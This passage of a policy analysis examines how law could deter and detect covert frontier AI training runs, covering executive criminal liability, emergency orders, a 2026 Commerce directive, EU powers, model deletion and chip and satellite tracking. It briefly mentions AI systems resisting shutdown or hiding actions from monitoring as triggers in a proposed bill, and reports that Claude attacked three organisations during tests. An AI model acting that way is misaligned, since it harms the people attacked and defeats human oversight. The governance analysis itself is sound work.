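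Founders are harder to deter. A founder who owns 10 percent of the company gains $500 million, so a prison sentence would have to be as bad as losing $3.3 billion to deter them. That figure overstates the difficulty, because extra money matters less to someone who is already rich, but staff are still easier to deter.

The company also needs researchers' help. Scher thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and that most of them could easily find lawful work. Suppose a secret run needs 30 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and reporting it because of the threat of prison. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 79 percent. In a team of five, it is only 23 percent. A company would try to choose loyal people and replace the rest with AI agents, which the threat of prison would not deter.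 It could also offer more money, but a huge bonus for a job that nobody may discuss would make people suspicious.

In June 2026, Scher informally estimated that criminalisation would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. Scher expects stigma and the withdrawal of investment to contribute to this drop, along with fear of punishment. The estimate is speculative, is not based on a data set, and depends on credible enforcement. It also assumes a draft international agreement that leaves the penalties to each country.

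The estimate also assumes that many countries ban the research together. If only one did, some researchers would move abroad. Even a 90 to 99 percent reduction in research effort could leave a dangerous project intact. If 20,000 people worked on frontier research before the ban, and their number fell in proportion to effort, 200 to 2,000 would continue, and they would tend to be the people least afraid of prison. They would probably achieve little if they were scattered around the world, but a few hundred of them in one well-funded company could do a lot.

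### Taking part, agreeing and looking away

The simplest case is against someone who takes part directly. If a law made it a crime to knowingly exceed a compute limit, the executive who ordered a training run over the limit and the researcher who launched it would be guilty. So would an engineer who knowingly helped by disguising the run in the logs. A technician who kept the chips working and believed they were serving customers would not be guilty.

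Prosecutors can also charge conspiracy. Under the general federal statute, two or more people commit this crime if they agree to break a federal law and one of them takes a step towards doing it. The maximum sentence is five years. Prosecutors can bring the charge before a training run finishes, or even starts, but they need evidence of the agreement. To get it, they often have to persuade a less important participant to testify in return for a lighter sentence.

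An executive may also be guilty through wilful blindness. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about a copied deep fryer. The company that copied it had asked a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying. An AI executive might similarly ask a lawyer to approve a project without saying how much compute it would use. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

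The test is hard to meet. Arner (2011), in *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, explains that the Court rejected a looser standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk". An executive who thinks there is a one in five chance that a team is breaking the limit, and does not ask, is therefore probably not liable under this test. The same is probably true of an executive who designed the company's reports years earlier to leave out compute totals, unless prosecutors can show that the executive later came to believe a violation was very likely and acted to avoid confirming it.

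### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts can convict an executive who knew nothing about the violation. Dotterweich was president of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over mislabelled and impure drugs, although it could not agree on whether the company was guilty. There was no evidence that he knew about the shipments, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that the public was helpless against bad drugs, while people in the business at least had a chance to find out about them.

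The US Supreme Court had earlier declined to define which employees were responsible enough to convict, but it gave a clearer test in *United States v. Park* (1975). Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but the authorities had already written to him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where largely the same people were in charge.

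Under *Park*, the prosecution must prove that the officer had the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and failed to do so. An officer who claims to have been powerless must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to act.

If Congress created a similar offence for undeclared training runs, the chief executive and the head of computing would be obvious defendants. They control the budget and the chips, so they would struggle to claim they were powerless. They would have good reason to install automatic limits on compute and check that the limits worked. An executive whose staff had forged the logs might have a defence.

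The responsible corporate officer doctrine would not automatically cover a law that limits compute. *Dotterweich* and *Park* both concerned a statute that protects people from dangerous food and drugs, and a court would have to decide whether a compute limit serves a similar purpose. In his dissent in *Dotterweich*, Justice Murphy argued that guilt is personal and that Congress must say clearly if it wants to punish officers who did not know of the crime. Lawmakers could avoid this dispute by specifying in the statute which officers are responsible.

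### Limits on the sentence

The doctrine works only with modest penalties. Park's fine was $50 on each of five counts. Cadwalader's *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* says the Justice Department rarely uses the doctrine to seek prison for supervisors.

A salmonella outbreak in 2010 made an estimated 56,000 Americans ill. Jack DeCoster owned the Iowa egg company responsible, and his son Peter helped run it. Both pleaded guilty as responsible officers but said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

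The Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016) upheld the sentences. The court said that Congress can make public welfare offences punishable without proof of a guilty mind if the penalty is "relatively small" and the conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation. It considered a maximum of one year in prison small enough, and contrasted this with another appeals court's decision that a felony with a two-year maximum was too severe.

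Even three-month prison sentences were controversial, and one of the three judges dissented. Another, Gruender, joined the majority only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He agreed with the dissent that imprisoning people for violations committed by others would raise serious constitutional concerns.

Lawmakers who want long sentences for covert training, such as the 20-year maximum that Sanders and Casar propose, will therefore almost certainly have to require proof of a guilty mind. Lawmakers could also add a lesser offence, as the food and drug law does. An executive would then face up to a year in prison for failing to prevent a hidden run and many more for knowingly ordering one. The lesser offence could be the better deterrent, because prosecutors could prove it much more often and Nagin's evidence suggests that certainty matters more than severity.

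### Naming the responsible manager in advance

British financial regulators used to have trouble establishing which senior banker was responsible for a bad decision. An official quoted in Financier Worldwide's *Regulatory enforcement action against significant influence holders (SIFs) and senior management* blamed complex management structures and the need to prove personal fault.

The Senior Managers Regime, introduced in 2016, addresses the first problem. As Law Gazette's *The low down* explains, regulators must approve senior managers, and a written statement sets out each manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule could require an AI developer to register one executive as responsible for all its training runs, including those of its subsidiaries, so that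 the executive could not later claim that another department was responsible for counting the compute.

The regime has produced few punishments. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* reports that the fine was only the third successful action against a senior manager for breaking the regime's conduct rules. By January 2023, regulators had imposed just one penalty under the regime, which Oxford Law Blogs (2023) described as a fraction of the manager's yearly pay. The regime may still make managers more careful, but a small chance of a small fine would do little to deter someone planning a secret training run.

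Britain also has a criminal offence, under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, that carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager over a decision that causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that the manager took, agreed to or failed to stop the decision, knew it might cause the failure, and fell far below the standard expected of someone in that position. They must also prove that the decision caused the failure. A commentator in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* thought a successful prosecution was very unlikely.

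### Australia's workplace manslaughter laws

Legislators can threaten executives with long prison sentences without requiring proof that they knew what was happening. In the Australian state of Victoria, company officers face up to 25 years in prison if their negligence causes a death at work, according to the Victorian Government's *Victorian Workplace Manslaughter Laws Now In Effect* (2020). WorkSafe Victoria's *Victoria's new workplace manslaughter offences* defines this negligence as conduct that falls far short of reasonable care and creates a high risk of death, serious injury or serious illness. Such conduct can include failing to supervise employees.

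An American compute law could adopt this standard. Gross negligence is a form of personal fault, and American courts already imprison people for more than a year for involuntary manslaughter, so the limits in the DeCoster case might not apply. But the Australian offence requires a death. A version for covert training would have to punish people for creating a risk, and jurors may find it harder to convict an executive when nobody has been hurt.

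Australian prosecutors had won only six industrial manslaughter convictions by May 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet that considers the laws a failure. The site compares that total with 180 workplace deaths in 2025, but many of those deaths may not have involved gross negligence.

The sentences have been much lighter than the maximum. WorkSafe Victoria's *Workplace manslaughter fine more than doubled to $3 million on appeal* (2025) describes the state's first case, in which a worker was crushed to death at a stonemasonry business. The company's fine rose from A$1.3 million to A$3 million, and its director received a two-year community order. The case was also easy in one respect, because the company had only one director and there was little doubt about who was in charge.

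### How often courts convict executives

Executives of large companies are much harder to convict. The British charity Spotlight on Corruption found in a 2024 review that the Serious Fraud Office had secured convictions of only two senior executives after taking action against 20 companies. The Financial Conduct Authority had fined banks 17 times for money-laundering failures, for a total of £777 million, but had acted against only one individual. Directors of small and medium-sized companies were far more likely to face convictions, fines and bans.

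A settlement with a company does not necessarily help prosecutors convict the individuals involved. Red Lion Chambers' *The Evolving Landscape of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* describes how Guralp Systems accepted a deferred prosecution agreement over alleged bribery. Prosecutors then tried the three people accused of the scheme on essentially the same facts, and all three were acquitted. A company may accept the prosecutors' account just to end the case, but a person facing prison has a strong reason to contest it. Browne Jacobson's *First SFO Deferred Prosecution Agreement conviction* reports that the Serious Fraud Office secured no convictions of people connected with such agreements until 2023.

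Low conviction rates greatly weaken the threat of prison for staff. Suppose the state punishes 15 percent of companies that hide a training run, and a given employee of a punished company has a 10 percent chance of conviction. The employee's overall risk is then 1.5 percent. To outweigh a gain of $1 million, the sentence would have to be as bad as losing $67 million, compared with $6.7 million if every employee of a punished company were convicted. The prison sentences in the Volkswagen case show that prosecutors can achieve better odds of conviction, but they had the company's admission and a product that anyone could test.

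### Indemnities, insurance and scapegoats

Companies can protect their staff from much of the financial cost of a prosecution. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets them pay an employee's legal fees during a case. They can also reimburse a criminal fine if the employee acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Liability insurance for directors and officers usually covers their defence until a final court ruling establishes deliberate wrongdoing. British law, however, does not let a company indemnify a director against a criminal fine or a regulator's penalty.

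Nobody can insure an employee against the loss of freedom. A company that stood to gain $5 billion could easily afford to promise $20 million to anyone who went to prison, but a promise made before the crime would be strong evidence of a conspiracy, and the employee could not enforce it in court. Paying employees' legal fees is easier to defend, because innocent staff need lawyers too, but it can encourage employees to stay loyal when they might otherwise testify.

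Junior staff may also take the blame. The logs of a secret run would show which engineer started it, while the executive may have approved it in an unrecorded conversation. A company seeking a lenient settlement has an incentive to direct investigators to the engineer. British corruption cases show a similar imbalance. Most prosecutions for misconduct in public office are of junior prison and police staff, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Corruption & economic crime prosecutions on the rise*, and only four senior officials had ever been convicted.

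In Victoria, prosecutors cannot charge employees who are not officers with workplace manslaughter, according to the Victorian Government Solicitor's Office's *New Victorian workplace manslaughter offences*. A compute law that gave junior staff complete immunity would go too far, because they would lose a strong reason to refuse to take part in an illegal training run. A better law would punish junior staff only if they knew the run was illegal, and would hold senior officers liable for negligence as well as for knowing violations.

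### Leaders who think the stakes justify the risk

Prison is a weaker threat to people who care more about the project than about their own freedom. Scher considers ideologically motivated researchers a possible source of violations, although those with few resources would probably make slow progress. The leader of a large developer could do much more. An executive who believes that a rival's AI will cause a catastrophe might accept ten years in prison to build a safer system first, and doubling the sentence would probably not change that decision.

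The law could still stop such a leader by deterring the people they rely on. A finance chief who has to hide the spending, or a data centre manager who has to falsify the records, may not share the leader's convictions. This deterrent is weakest in a small company whose founders have hired like-minded people, and it will weaken everywhere as AI agents take over more of the work.

### The danger to lawful research

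The threat of prison could also frighten researchers whose work is legal and useful. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to deceive people to study how to detect deception. They may also develop a training method that makes models more reliable and, as a side effect, more capable. If a law banned research that "advances frontier capabilities", they could not be sure whether it covered their work. Scher leaves open what research an agreement should forbid, notes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and warns that badly implemented restrictions could harm legitimate work.

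A vague law would deter these researchers more than it would deter a company planning a covert run. Suppose a university researcher considers a prison sentence as bad as losing $5 million. Even a 1 percent chance of conviction is then equivalent to an expected loss of $50,000, which may be more than the researcher expects to gain from the study. A risk of that size would have little effect on a developer expecting to make $5 billion.

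Requiring proof that researchers knew their work was illegal would protect them, though it would also help executives who claim ignorance. A compute limit is clearer than a ban on certain ideas, but it misses dangerous research that needs few chips. Scher also suggests that researchers in high-risk fields could register their plans with the authorities in advance. The authorities would be responsible if they wrongly approved a plan, and anyone who evaded registration would have little excuse. They would have to answer quickly, perhaps with automated checks, because a safety researcher who must wait months for permission may choose another topic.

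## Stopping orders, licence revocation and the speed of enforcement

The largest training runs take three to four months, while the state usually takes years to punish a company. The prospect of a fine or prison sentence may deter a covert run, but to stop one already under way, the state needs an order that takes effect within days or weeks.

### How long a prosecution takes

A federal prosecution in the United States begins with agents gathering documents and interviewing staff. The company's lawyers can slow them down by contesting subpoenas or claiming legal privilege. If prosecutors find enough evidence, they ask a grand jury, a panel of citizens, to approve charges. Federal law sets a 70-day deadline for starting the trial, but judges can exclude time spent on legal motions and allow much longer in complex cases. Sentencing usually comes several months after a conviction, and appeals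 can add years.

In the Super Micro case, the alleged smuggling had lasted nearly two and a half years before prosecutors charged anyone, and the co-founder's court date is 14 months after the charges. The table shows how long some other well-known cases took. The last two are European Commission administrative cases, which did not need a criminal trial.

| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time taken | Complete 100-day training runs in that time |
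|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Andersen | Firm admits destroying Enron documents, January 2002 | Conviction, June 2002 | 5 months | 1 |
| Boeing | Second 737 MAX crash, March 2019 | Deferred prosecution agreement, January 2021 | 22 months | 6 |
| Volkswagen | Researchers publish road tests, May 2014 | Guilty plea, March 2017 | 34 months | 10 |
| Apple | Commission opens investigation, March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 | 13 months | 3 |
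| X | Commission opens investigation, December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months | 7 |

Arthur Andersen's case moved unusually fast because the charge was narrow, the firm had already admitted that its staff shredded documents, and the partner in charge of the Enron account pleaded guilty and testified. A prosecutor who charged an AI developer only with lying about a training run might also move faster than one who had to prove everything about the run. But even Andersen's five months is longer than most training runs, and the table leaves out the time before anyone noticed the offence, which was about eight years at Volkswagen.

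A late penalty can still deter other companies, but it cannot undo the research that the offender has already done with its model. By the time of the verdict, the company may also be richer and more useful to the government than when it broke the law.

Stopping a run early has a different effect, because it reduces the gain. In the earlier example, a covert run was worth $5 billion and the state detected half of all such runs. If the state stopped each detected run before the model became useful, the expected gain would fall to $2.5 billion. The penalty needed to outweigh that gain would fall from about $33 billion to about $17 billion, even if prosecutors won no extra cases. But the order has to come early, because developers save intermediate versions of a model throughout training. A company stopped on day 90 of 100 may keep something nearly as good as the finished model.

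### Injunctions and emergency orders

An American court can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. If warning the company would cause irreparable harm, the judge can act without hearing its side, but the order then expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. To stop a training run for longer, the government would normally have to persuade the judge that it will probably win the case and that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. This is much easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

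*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a 1979 case in which the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The judge blocked publication a day after the government asked, and issued a longer injunction less than three weeks later. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. A court can act quickly enough to interrupt a training run, but its order is of little use once someone outside its control has a copy of the model.

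An injunction also needs a legal basis. A court could enforce a ban on unapproved training, but California's SB 53 contains no such ban, so a judge applying it would have few grounds for ordering a developer to shut down its chips.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from US Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not reply within five days. Penalties for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day, or $2 billion over 100 days, so a company with $5 billion at stake might prefer to pay. A court order obtained by the Attorney General would be a stronger deterrent, because executives who defy one risk jail.

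Lieu's bill would miss most covert runs. The incidents that trigger the emergency power include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company could hide a system from the government without any such incident occurring. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

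### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

The US government has already forced an AI developer to withdraw its best models within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice.

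On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted organisations from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the episode began.

Commerce could act so fast because it used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, but never so broadly. No other agency reviewed the order. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

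Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but the procedure moved so quickly that nobody outside the government had a chance to test it before the models went offline.

The order may also have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Someone who queries a model over the internet receives an answer, not the model, so it is doubtful that the developer has exported any technology. Mayer Brown points to three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to software as outside export controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the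 order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. A government can therefore get results from an order of doubtful legality if the company obeys at once and the dispute ends before a judge rules.

A covert run would be harder to stop this way. Fable and Mythos were publicly known, and Anthropic's customers would have noticed if it had ignored the order. Export controls also depend on foreigners getting access to the technology. A similar letter could disrupt a training team with many foreign members, but the company's American staff could continue the run.

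### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States has no statutory licence for training AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine advanced models, and expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited for government approval before releasing it broadly.

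Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, considers this a licensing system in all but name. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that the administration has not published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers and who has access to it. In an earlier article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner objects that Congress never explicitly authorised this power and that a president could abuse it, for example by delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

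This kind of discretion can get results that no law requires. The letter that partly lifted the controls said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But discretion is a poor deterrent to covert training, because the government's approval concerns the release of a model, and a company can avoid needing it by keeping the model to itself. Unpredictable use of this power also gives a company another motive to hide a model, if declaring it could lead to its withdrawal on a Friday evening for undisclosed reasons.

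### What the government could take away

Without a training licence to revoke, the government would have to use other permissions. It could refuse export licences, and state or local authorities might withdraw an environmental permit for a data centre's gas turbines. These permissions exist for other purposes, so a court might reject their use as punishment for training a model.

The government can also stop buying from a company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how President Trump and the Secretary of War acted against Anthropic in early 2026. Within a week, they had declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The court called the official record behind these measures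 "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

A real training licence would make a violation simpler to prove. Mark and Scher suggest several models for one, including nuclear regulation, under which a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. If large training runs needed a licence, the state would only have to show that a run was large enough to need one and had none, not that it was dangerous. The state could also suspend a developer's licence for other runs while it investigated. Suspension could be worse than a fine for a company with a big lawful business, but the threat would not affect a small group running one secret cluster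 without a licence.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. For a developer with many European customers, losing access to the EU market could easily cost more than the fine.

But the Commission's power applies to models on the market, so it has nothing to withdraw if a company keeps a covert model for research. It is not clear that the Commission could withdraw the company's lawful models in retaliation, and it cannot order the company to shut down chips in Texas.

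The Commission's response to the summer's AI break-ins suggests that it will act more slowly than the Commerce Department. OpenAI disclosed its breach of Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. In October, the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December, the Commission was still saying publicly that it was assessing the replies. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, enough time for one of the largest training runs.

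The investigations would also test whether the AI Act covers internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Both incidents happened during tests, but people familiar with the matter think they could still count as a failure to assess risks, according to Stanciuc. If the Commission wins that argument, it will have a better basis for investigating a covert model that a company uses only for research. If it loses, companies will have even more reason to use the Act's research exemption to hide such models.

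### The corporate death penalty

Dissolution is the harshest penalty a company can face. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, it would mean cancelling the company's charter and permanently stopping its business, according to MeriTalk. A version of this already exists in state law, for example in Delaware, where the attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that has abused its powers.

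Dissolution ends the company's legal existence, but its data centres, staff and models remain. Someone would buy the chips, and a rival could hire the researchers the following week. Unless the law also specified what should happen to the covert model, the liquidator might sell it as the company's most valuable asset.

Shareholders and founders would still lose heavily, so the threat could deter them if they believed it. The Arthur Andersen case shows that a government will sometimes risk destroying a major company. The firm was eventually fined only $500,000, but its business ended because it lost its clients, many of them before the verdict, and its right to audit publicly listed companies. However, four other large accounting firms could take over its work, so the government did not need Andersen to keep the audit system running.

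In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018, the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then said he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business. The government lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine, another $400 million held in escrow, new management and outside monitoring.

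ZTE's punishment was still severe, and it might well deter a company that had no president to intervene on its behalf. But the case also shows that a ban severe enough to put a company out of business creates pressure to lift the ban. Here the pressure came from trade negotiations with China and from American suppliers that were losing sales, even though the United States did not depend on ZTE.

A frontier developer could be much better protected. The government may use its models in military and intelligence work, other businesses may have built their products on them, and officials might fear handing the lead to China. But the attack on Anthropic in early 2026 shows that an administration may be willing to cut off a developer whose products it uses. That willingness seems to depend on politics as much as on the offence, which makes it hard for a company to predict.

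The threat of dissolution deters a company much less if it doubts that the government would carry it out. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion would gain $5 billion from a covert run and faces a 15 percent chance of conviction for it. If conviction would certainly lead to dissolution and wipe out the company's value, the expected loss is $30 billion. If the company thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the government would dissolve it after a conviction, the expected loss is $3 billion, which is less than the gain. A six-month ban on large training runs might deter the company more, because the government could impose one without shutting down the services its own agencies use.

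### Orders to delete a model

A court or regulator could instead try to take away the company's gains by ordering it to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several such orders. In 2019, it ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete data collected deceptively from Facebook users, along with any algorithms derived from that data. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos without proper consent. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over an app that collected children's data, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

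These cases show that an American regulator can demand that a company destroy a model as well as the data used to train it. But they concerned data that companies had obtained or used improperly. A covert run might use only lawful data, so Congress would probably have to authorise deletion as a penalty for exceeding a compute limit or hiding a run.

Deletion is also hard to verify. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A company could keep a copy abroad, and a regulator would struggle to prove that none existed. The order would have to cover intermediate versions and any smaller models trained on the original's outputs. Otherwise, the company could delete the original and keep much of its capability.

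Even a company that complied honestly would keep what its staff had learned, so it could repeat the run without redoing most of the research. But it would have to redo the computation and would lose several months. If it had cheated mainly to get ahead of its rivals, the delay might remove much of its gain.

Prosecutors may also need the model as evidence. Lieu's bill would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training. It would be sensible to seize every known copy, keep one under the court's control until the case ends, and then destroy it. Sanders and Casar's bill would have the new agency oversee the destruction of any superintelligent system.

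### Constitutional objections to licensing

Developers could challenge a licensing requirement for AI training under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They could argue that code and models are forms of expression, and that requiring a licence is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them and use them to communicate ideas, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They base this distinction partly on Daniel Bernstein's challenge to a licensing rule that stopped him from publishing his encryption code. The Supreme Court has never settled the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also finds it unclear whether weights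 are speech, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify each refusal. Courts apply a more lenient test to rules that don't depend on the content of speech. This favours a limit on computation, which applies equally to a model that writes poetry and one that designs software. A developer could reply that restricting the means of producing speech also restricts speech, and cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. But that tax singled out the press, while a compute limit would apply to anyone training a large model.

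The government would have more trouble with a ban on sharing research ideas. Mark and Scher expect courts to demand evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which is hard to provide before the harm has occurred. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow legal path even for regulating models whose weights anyone can download. A company that trains a model in secret has a weaker free speech claim because it is trying to keep the model from the public.

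Licensing could also fail if an agency created it without clear authorisation from Congress, which the Supreme Court requires before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would need to pass a new law, and worry that the usual process for writing regulations is too slow for AI. Congress could address this by setting the main rules itself and letting the agency adjust the compute threshold quickly within limits.

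The Constitution allows the state to act before holding a hearing in some emergencies, so stopping a training run without one would not necessarily violate a developer's right to due process. In 1988, the Supreme Court let a federal regulator suspend an indicted bank president without a prior hearing, because the law guaranteed one soon afterwards. A training law could similarly let an agency pause a run at once, but require the agency to justify the pause to a judge within two weeks. A mistaken two-week pause in a 100-day run would be expensive but would rarely ruin an honest developer.

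## How a hidden training run can be detected

A court can stop a training run within days, but only if the state knows about it. The worked example used a detection rate of 50% for covert runs, but nobody knows the real rate, which probably depends on the size of the run and where the chips are. Investigators have to find the chips if the company never declared them, or find out what they are being used for if they are in a declared data centre.

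### Chip sales records

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Because there are so few suppliers, an investigator can compare the number of chips a company bought with the number in its declared data centres, and ask where the rest went.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how many AI chips can be traced using public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

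Finding the chips is harder. Epoch AI has located only 15 percent of them, but it was looking for large sites that it could check through public sources. A government that can demand company records should do much better.

In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to track every AI chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, most of them in giant data centres and the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The group also estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute.

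The million chips left over in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would be about 5 percent of the total, over three times the AI Futures Project's 1.5 percent. The gap is unsurprising because the first figure comes from public data, while the second assumes two cooperative governments with auditors in the chip factories. Even 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for between four and nine simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP if all were as fast as H100s. A single company would have trouble gathering that many unnoticed, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what one offender could hide than to a forecast.

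Sales records become unreliable once chips change hands. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled to China, and trade records show only a little of where smuggled chips went. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case alone. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned.

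There is no fixed size below which records fail to reveal a hidden training run. But a discrepancy of 20 chips could be a clerical error, while a discrepancy of 10,000 would be hard to explain that way.

### Satellite images

AI chips turn their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is often visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

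Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW). This figure comes from one analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The true limit could be lower, because four misses are very few and intelligence agencies may have better methods.

The table shows how a site's visible signs shrink with its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the power figure for the largest site, and the others come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The run times use the same assumptions about chip speed as the earlier estimate for 10^26 FLOP.

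| H100s at one site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers | 3 to 8 days | 33 to 78 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers | 33 to 78 days | 11 to 26 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 11 to 26 months | 9 to 21 years |
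| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 to 21 years | Over 90 years |

To finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP at one site within a year, a company would need a site big enough for satellites to detect. A run of 10^25 FLOP is much easier to hide, because a few thousand chips could finish it in under a year. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and AB 1 would set the same threshold in California.

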